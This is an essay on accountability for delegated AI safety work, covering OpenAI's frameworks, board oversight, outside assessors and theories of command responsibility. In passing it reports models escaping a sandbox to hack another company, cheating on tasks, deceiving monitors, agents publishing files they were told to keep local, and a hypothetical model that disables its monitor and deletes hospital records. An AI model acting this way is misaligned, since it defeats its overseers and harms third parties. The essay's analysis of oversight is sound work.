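# Accountability when AI companies delegate safety work to specialist teams

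## What does it mean to delegate safety work and stay accountable for it?

Companies that build large AI models divide safety work among in-house specialist teams, whose main job is to assess or reduce the models' risks. Some staff test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, others build the filters and monitors that limit misuse, and others guard the computers that run the model. Executives set budgets and schedules and decide when to release a model to the public, but they delegate most of the safety work. To delegate is to give another person or team a task and some authority to carry it out.

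Delegation becomes difficult when something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI executive, the forum might be a board of directors, a regulator or a court.

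The legal doctrine of command responsibility holds military commanders answerable for subordinates' crimes that the commanders failed to prevent or punish. For AI companies, the questions are whether executives similarly stay accountable for safety once specialists do the work, what weakens that accountability, and which ways of organising the work keep it clear.

### From training plan to release

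Research leaders first propose a model's size, training data and computing power, and executives approve the budget and schedule. The pre-training team then trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After this, the model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled way of behaving towards a user.

A post-training team makes safety decisions when it cleans training data and tunes graders, even where its members have no safety title. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes post-training in its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* as the stage at which staff align the model to human preferences. Staff also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks to a model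 that cheated, training reinforces the cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggests cleaning the training data and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

Capability testers try to find the most dangerous things the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. To measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request. They start with automated tests and may follow up with slower "deep dives" involving human experts or outside laboratories. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

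Other staff work on safeguards. They identify the ways harm could occur and choose measures against each: training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to users the company trusts. They write a Safeguards Report on how well these measures work and how much risk remains.

Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves who could copy them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, mentions encryption, logging and approval by more than one person. Security staff also protect sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where models run during training and tests. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a sandbox during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered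 changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Product teams decide which service will offer the model, what features it gets and who may use it, and their choices can make it necessary to reassess the model's safety. For example, if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or adds significant new features, the old reports may no longer apply, and the framework then requires a new assessment.

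Both reports go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, which makes a recommendation. Senior management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's path into research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment. Harm can come before the last stage, as when a model under test harmed Hugging Face. Public launch is therefore a late point to start asking who is in charge of safety.

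### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsible" and "accountable" as synonyms. For a delegated decision it helps to keep four ideas apart:

- Authority is the recognised power to decide, spend or stop something.
- A person is responsible for a task if he or she has the duty to do it.
- A person is accountable for an outcome if he or she must explain it to someone who can impose consequences.
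- A person or company is liable if the law can make them pay a penalty or damages.

One release decision can divide these among several people. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Someone then has to decide whether to release it, and on what terms.

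Under the 2025 framework, staff are responsible for the tests and the two reports, and the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. "OpenAI Leadership" decides whether to release the model and can reject the group's recommendation. Leadership answers to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's power over leadership matters because, on Bovens's definition, an executive who explains a decision to people with no power over her has only informed them.

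OpenAI assigns legal responsibility separately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. That framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release could therefore raise a legal question even if its potential harms were far smaller than those the company's own release rules address.

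California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those Bonta considers risky. Such an order could cost the company a great deal without settling which executive should answer for which choice.

Authority, knowledge and accountability can easily end up with different people. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes people who have authority but little information, people who contribute expertise but have no authority, and people who must answer for a process they cannot redesign. In the Astra case, the executive who approves a release may have read only a summary of the cyber tests, while the tester who understands them best cannot block the release. The paper also discusses Elish's idea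 of the "moral crumple zone", in which the visible human operator gets the blame although effective control lies elsewhere. An engineer who wrongly dismisses an alert at night could be in that position if someone else had set the staffing and the deadline.

The details of OpenAI's arrangement may change. The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

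### Why companies delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate safety work is expertise. Specialists wrote OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, which follow the making of a weapon through five stages, from the first idea to its release. An executive would need a biologist's training to judge whether a model gave good advice on a failed laboratory step. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, go further and write that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since whoever runs a test sees an odd result before anyone has summarised it for management. However, an executive who delegates work because she lacks the expertise to do it will also find it hard to check the results.

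The amount of work is another reason to delegate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, which made coordination on safety harder. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly to involve a chief executive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff who receive it have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

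Companies also want a check on the people who build the models. A researcher who has spent a year on a model has more reason to read a doubtful test result generously than a colleague with a different job. Banks and other firms often formalise this kind of check in the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who challenge it, and internal auditors who report to the board.

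A company can also delegate some of the checking to outside organizations. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to help than to inspection. ITPro describes deep access and public reports for the evaluators but does not mention any power to stop a release.

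Delegation also creates a new duty to explain. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that delegation between people works because whoever exercises the delegated authority can face consequences for its use. A head of testing answers to the executive who gave her the task. The executive still answers to a board, and he must now also explain to it why he gave her the task and how much money and time he gave her to do it.

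### Doing, advising and deciding

An executive can hand over three different things: the work, the advice, or the decision itself. OpenAI's framework contains all of them.

Staff who run evaluations and write up the results do the safety work, while the Safety Advisory Group mostly gives advice. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI set the group up to help leadership and the board prepare for "the safety decisions they need to make". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* keeps this division. The group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It may also ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. An executive who follows this advice may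 therefore never see a more cautious option that the advisers considered and dropped.

Despite its name, the group also makes some decisions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and can recommend no further action if it finds that the model has crossed none. Leadership makes the final decision on recommendations, but by then the group may have already decided much of what leadership will be asked to consider.

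The 30-minute rule delegates a decision more openly. It is close to stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run or a release without first getting anyone else's consent, but it applies only to the activity that triggered the alert.

Suppose OpenAI releases a model and a criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the testers were careless, they must answer for the test, and the executive must answer for the staff and time she gave them. If the advisers warned against release and she overruled them, she must explain the decision. If she had given the release decision to the safety team, the team must explain it, and she must explain why she chose that team and what limits she set. This works only if everyone knew beforehand what she had delegated. Otherwise she can say she followed the experts, the experts can say they only advised, and an outsider can't tell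 who is right.

Published rules do not always specify who accepts a risk, meaning who decides to go ahead although a known risk remains. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that it makes such decisions by weighing the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards and adding a safety margin. It also documents why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that might change. The passage states only that a model "may be approved", without identifying who approves it. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more about the governance of deployment.

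### Safety outcomes and training outcomes

A harmful release is a safety outcome, in which someone outside the company gets hurt or loses money. A company can also produce a model that deceives its supervisors or flatters its users. This behavior is a training outcome, and it may exist for months before it harms anyone.

Accountability is easier to trace for a release than for a model's flattery, because a release has a date, a set of reports and a person who approved it, while flattery usually has none of these. If the people who rate a model's answers slightly prefer the ones that agree with them, the model will drift towards agreement over many thousands of ratings, even though nobody chose that result and each instruction to the raters may have looked sensible. Flattery on its own also wouldn't cross any threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, whose categories concern weapons, cyberattacks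 and self-improving AI. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means, but this framework doesn't require any executive to accept flattery as a risk before a model is released.

California's lawsuit covers both kinds of outcome. Bonta objects to the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that OpenAI has trained models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

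Who is to blame when a model deceives depends largely on the cause. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* notes that moral responsibility may depend on what a person knew and could control. If no laboratory yet knows how to train deception out of a capable model, it is hard to blame an executive for the deception itself, but if she knew of the problem, she can fairly be asked why she chose to continue training. If the deception came from faulty graders that a team had no time to fix, the person to question is whoever set the schedule.

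OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and was still developing a framework for it. The existing rules require safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold. Requiring documentation before every frontier run would add a requirement for models below that level. If a named person had to read the documentation and agree to continue, that person would be accountable for the outcome of training, as someone can be for a release.

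## Who decides on safety in the main AI companies?

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which has since become one of OpenAI's outside assessors, found provisions on accountability in all twelve. It counted even an intention to set up oversight, so a company could meet the standard without disclosing who approves a release.

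OpenAI gives a fuller answer in its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, who make the decisions. However, OpenAI identifies these people only by position, not by name.

### Who decides at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as a single person: the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. That person makes all final decisions under the framework, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The same person must also provide the resources for the safety work.

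The chief executive's right to designate someone makes it harder to know who is accountable. OpenAI sets no limits on whom the chief executive may choose and doesn't promise to announce the choice. If Altman chose the head of a product team, the same person could set a launch date and accept the risks of meeting it. People outside the company might never learn whether Altman had made the decision himself.

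Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them, which OpenAI says is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. A member who has repeatedly advised against releases therefore depends on leadership, whose plans she opposed, for another term. This doesn't show that anyone has lost a place for giving unwelcome advice, but the rules wouldn't prevent it.

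The group can't delay a release by withholding its advice either. Leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". A reasonable argument for this is that if the group had a veto, a chief executive could blame it for failing to block a harmful release. With a single decision-maker, everyone knows whom to question. The drawback is that a group of experts convinced that a model is dangerous can't stop its release, however strong their evidence.

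OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and could compare it with the eventual release to see whether leadership overruled the group. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the decision, with any redactions it thinks necessary, but it does not promise to give the public the group's recommendation.

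### What the board can do

In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

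OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Six months later the company changed its corporate structure, after what Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called extensive negotiations with his office. Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. The framework's account of the committee's powers may therefore be incomplete, because it predates those concessions.

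The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side. It also has a role in changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and several senior officers, such as the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose changes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process and decide which updates the framework needs. Material updates go "for oversight" to the committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the European code of practice. OpenAI doesn't explain whether either body must approve an update before it takes effect.

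The committee's role in individual decisions is also unclear. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, the committee could examine every important decision or only a few. This matters because the directors' power to demand a report is useful only if they know there is something to ask about.

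### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The company's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI also promised stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it worked on the safeguards and the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

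In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still cited the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis.

OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Leadership decides what that standard is, because it makes the final decision on changes to the framework, as it does on releases, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. The chief executive can therefore approve the standard and later decide that a particular model meets it. Within the company, only the board could reverse either decision.

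Another clause lets OpenAI's leadership lower the requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, and the public acknowledgement at least lets outsiders ask about the decision. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

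The company has also added safety decisions earlier in a model's development. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has strengthened its requirements for training and testing, and a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before release.

OpenAI introduced a separate procedure for models that misbehave in September. Researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, from April 2026, it had told a group of AI agents to complete a workbook using only local files. The agents struggled to share files, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. Senior leaders are well placed to understand such a problem, but they may also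 have supervised the training that caused it, in which case they would be deciding whether to investigate their own work.

### Who tests OpenAI's models

OpenAI's own staff carry out most of the testing under the framework, but it is not entirely clear which team they now belong to. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

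OpenAI will work with third parties to test a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Neither arrangement gives outsiders the right to insist on a test.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026 go further. ITPro reports that assessors can use unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. One of the four, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI presents the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

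The assessors' independence is disputed. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, says that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

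OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both accounts can be true, because access to models and access to people serve different purposes. An assessor with a model and its training data can check whether a test result is right. To find out whether an executive ignored the result, she would probably need to talk to the person who reported it, and that person may not want the company to know about the conversation.

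### How the other companies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the work. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

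Each criterion received a score between 0% and 100%. A company got 0% if its framework didn't mention the matter, 25% if it gave limited information and 75% if it gave substantial detail with minor gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned lower scores than firm commitments. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria was whether a company had a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk across the company. The median score was 0%. Anthropic, which calls its version of the role the Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

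The table combines these results with METR's December 2025 comparison, which recorded whether each framework contained conditions for halting a release or halting development. It uses the framework versions METR listed.

| Company | Framework | Conditions for halting a release | Conditions for halting development | Executive risk officer | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes | Yes | No similar role found | 35% |
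| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Yes | Yes | Described in detail | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | No similar role found | 12% |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | No similar role found | 15% |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | No | No similar role found | 16% |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Related role mentioned | 25% |

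Anthropic's row describes an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before the company released version 3 in February 2026. Their score shows that the earlier policy described the officer's job well, but we can't infer from it what the officer may decide alone under the current policy, or how that authority relates to that of the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

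The companies also differ in how firmly they commit to halting work. In a passage that METR quotes, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. An executive who continued anyway would be breaking a published promise. Microsoft writes that its assessments inform decisions about safeguards and deployment, which leaves more to the decision-makers' judgement. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so an executive there who continued could argue that the company had never promised to stop.

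The median governance score across all twelve companies was 20%. Seven scored 0% on internal audit because their frameworks gave auditors no role in checking whether staff and executives had followed the rules. A board without internal auditors has to rely on the executives it oversees for much of its information.

Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power may be unfair, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with the median of 20%. This was the largest gap in any of the four areas. A company could close most of it without new science, because at least one competitor has already published each of the provisions.

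The scores measure documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published description of a model and its test results), although xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful internal practices but a short public document would score too low. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well for promising an audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise to find problems.

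The ranking also depends on the evidence considered. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence about companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, the company with the second-highest governance score. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

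I would therefore trust the study more on what is missing from the frameworks than on which company is safest.

### Who controls the training targets

Safety frameworks mainly govern what a company does about a dangerous model. Other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, describe how the company wants its models to behave and serve as targets for training. People who can change these documents can change the behaviour that training rewards, so they have some authority over safety even without a safety title.

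OpenAI relies on the Model Spec for at least two safety purposes, one of which is addressing persuasion. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and chose to handle it through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The advisory group's assessments under the framework cover the tracked categories, and the framework has no provision for sending the group a proposal to loosen the Model Spec's rules on political manipulation.

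OpenAI also lists the Model Spec among possible safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own initiative. This safeguard relies on the specification ruling out every route to severe harm and the model reliably following it. A Safeguards Report could cite the Model Spec as evidence that a release is safe. A later edit to the Model Spec could weaken that evidence without any change to the report. The framework doesn't identify who owns the Model Spec or who must approve changes to it.

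OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but has no settled threshold for it. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When it announced the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* has a clearer decision procedure but does not cover manipulation.

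Stelling and colleagues scored only safety frameworks, so Anthropic's governance score of 49% doesn't indicate who may amend its constitution.

### What the documents leave unsaid

The *Preparedness Framework* allows Altman to release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group recommends against it. OpenAI promises to investigate violations of the framework and take corrective action, but rejecting the group's advice isn't a violation. The framework doesn't require Altman to give the group his reasons, or to tell the board's committee before the release that he has overruled the group.

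The committee could ask Altman to explain, and the board could reverse the decision. In Bovens's terms, the directors are a forum that can question him and pass judgement. The framework specifies what can happen to the decision but doesn't mention any consequence for the person who made it. If Altman had designated someone else to decide, it would also be unclear whether he had to answer for that person's choice or only for the appointment.

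The person responsible is even harder to identify when the harmful decision comes before a release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 placeholders for parties the state hasn't identified. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, "we" will select a point at which the framework's procedures apply, but OpenAI doesn't assign that choice to any office.

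Most of the other frameworks are vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary language for steps as important as pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. If one of those companies ignored its own experts, an outsider who knew of the advice could still not know whom to ask about it.

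## Does a leader remain responsible for what a specialist team does?

If a model causes harm after its release, OpenAI's board can ask the chief executive to explain himself. It is a separate question whether he is morally responsible, meaning he deserves some of the blame, when other people did the safety work.

Suppose a safety team finds that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The team warns the chief executive in writing, but she releases the model on schedule. A month later, the model switches off the monitoring software at a hospital and deletes patient records. The chief executive didn't build the model, and nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

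### Why the leader might stay responsible

Before a safety team starts work, an executive chooses who leads it, how many testers it has and when they must finish. If she gives five people two weeks for a job that needs twenty people and two months, she is partly to blame for the gaps in their report. She also hears the team's warnings and may be the only person who can act on them. In the hospital example, only the chief executive could move the release date.

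The executive also gains from the release, through her shares and her reputation, and it seems unfair for her to keep the gains from a risky decision while the people who warned her take the blame. But gain alone is a weak reason to hold her responsible, because a junior employee with shares also profits and has done nothing wrong. Gain matters mainly because it tempts an executive to treat a warning as less serious than it is, and she can be expected to know this about herself.

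Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the development of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, made the best-known case for continued responsibility. "You may delegate it, but it is still with you," he said of responsibility in testimony to Congress, which the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* dates to 1961. In the longer version in the Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, Rickover adds that a person who shares responsibility with others keeps an undiminished portion. On this view, one person's blame doesn't reduce another's, so a careless tester can be fully to blame for the test without lessening the executive's blame for the deadline.

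The US Navy applies a similar rule to its captains. Under Article 0802 of the Navy Regulations (also in 32 C.F.R. § 700.802), a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute unless a competent authority has relieved the captain of it or the regulations provide otherwise. A captain may delegate authority for "the execution of details" but remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the entire command.

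Neither Rickover's statement nor the regulation proves that the person in charge is always at fault. A navy has a practical reason for such a rule, since a captain who can't pass on the blame will check the work more carefully. That reason applies even to a captain who did everything right. The rule therefore supports making leaders answer for what happened, but blaming them for it requires a further argument.

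### Too much to know, too many people

The main objection to holding a leader responsible is that people deserve blame only for what they could have known and controlled, so it seems odd to blame an executive for missing what her specialists missed.

In a large organisation it is also hard to say who caused what. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) objects to picturing a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. In the hospital example, one engineer may have written a poor grader, another may have made the monitor easy to switch off, and a product manager may have given the model access to patient records. Each choice might have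 looked reasonable to the person who made it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, prefers to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion that would excuse them. He argues that blaming an individual who couldn't have prevented the harm either punishes that person unfairly or lets them "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Blaming only the organisation, he argues, either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

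Many common excuses fail this test, including the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. An AI executive could argue, for example, that a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model. Thompson replies that if this excused her, it would also excuse the competitor, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the harm would not have happened without it.

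Ignorance is a better excuse, but not if it was deliberate or negligent. According to Thompson, an executive is responsible even for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

Thompson applies this to the credit-rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to some very risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Some of the agencies' own analysts knew that the securities were nearly worthless. Thompson doesn't think any executives who didn't know this should be excused. The analysts knew more than the executives, as specialists do in AI companies, so the executives had a reason to ask them.

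The rating agencies could also say they had no choice. Investment banks pressed them relentlessly for high ratings, and rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Thompson answers that having few options doesn't remove responsibility, but that we have to judge people by the options they had. The agencies could have lowered their ratings earlier, since they lowered them eventually. An AI executive under pressure from investors may be unable to cancel a model, but she could still release it to fewer customers or keep it away from hospital records.

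These replies show that many executives deserve some blame, but not that an executive deserves all of it. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than we could reasonably blame its members for, even when we add up their individual faults.

### How delegation changes the duty

A leader who delegates safety work no longer has to run the tests herself, but she has to choose competent people, give them enough time and money, question what they tell her and correct the problems she learns about.

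A leader can do much of this without being an expert. An executive who can't interpret a cybersecurity test can still ask how long the testers wanted and how long they got. She can ask whether any of them disagreed with the summary, and what result would have made them advise against release. If the answers worry her, she can pay another team to repeat the test. The chief executive in the hospital example needed even less expertise, because her team had already told her about the fault. She failed because she neither corrected it nor limited the release.

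A leader also has to make sure that warnings can reach her. Thompson discusses Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism adviser who had more regular and direct access to the president under Bill Clinton than under George W. Bush. Clarke thought the Bush administration had downgraded his office. Thompson argues that an inquiry has to find out whether particular officials failed or the organisation was defective. If an AI executive moves her safety team further down the company and then misses its warning, she can't excuse herself only by saying that it never arrived, because she chose the structure that kept it from her.

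The argument from changed duties has limits, most obviously when nobody could have found the fault. An executive might choose excellent testers, give them all the time they want and ask good questions, and the model might still do something no available test could have revealed. Blaming her for missing that fault would be unfair. But if the testers told her their methods couldn't rule out serious faults of that kind, she accepted the risk when she released the model, and she can be asked whether the benefits justified it.

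Questions also have limits, because they can reveal a rushed or divided team more easily than a confident team that is wrong. A second team may share the first one's blind spots, so a non-expert eventually has to trust someone.

The problem of many hands can return when we ask who designed the organisation. Several executives may have shaped it over many years, and some may have left. Thompson proposes giving particular people the continuing job of finding and correcting defects in the structure, so that it's clear whom to blame if they neglect it. He wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two can conflict. Overseers learn a lot from friends inside the organisation, but those friendships can make them less independent.

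### What command responsibility requires

Military law has a more precise test for when a superior is responsible for other people's acts. In one of its best-known early cases, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops, who murdered civilians in the Philippines during the Second World War.

In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try Yamashita and held that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to prevent war crimes by their troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or knowing about them, and that American attacks had disrupted his ability to control his troops. If Murphy was right, the case shows that holding leaders responsible because of their rank can be unfair when it gives too little weight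 to what they knew and could control.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out when superiors are responsible for crimes committed by people under them. The superior must have had effective control over those people, had a certain degree of knowledge of the crimes, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power. The crimes must also have resulted from the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

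Effective control depends on what a superior can do in practice. The chief executive in the hospital example could reassign her staff, pay for more tests and stop the release, so she had considerable control over the work. Her control over the model was less certain, because the fault involved the model escaping supervision, but she did control whether the hospital received it.

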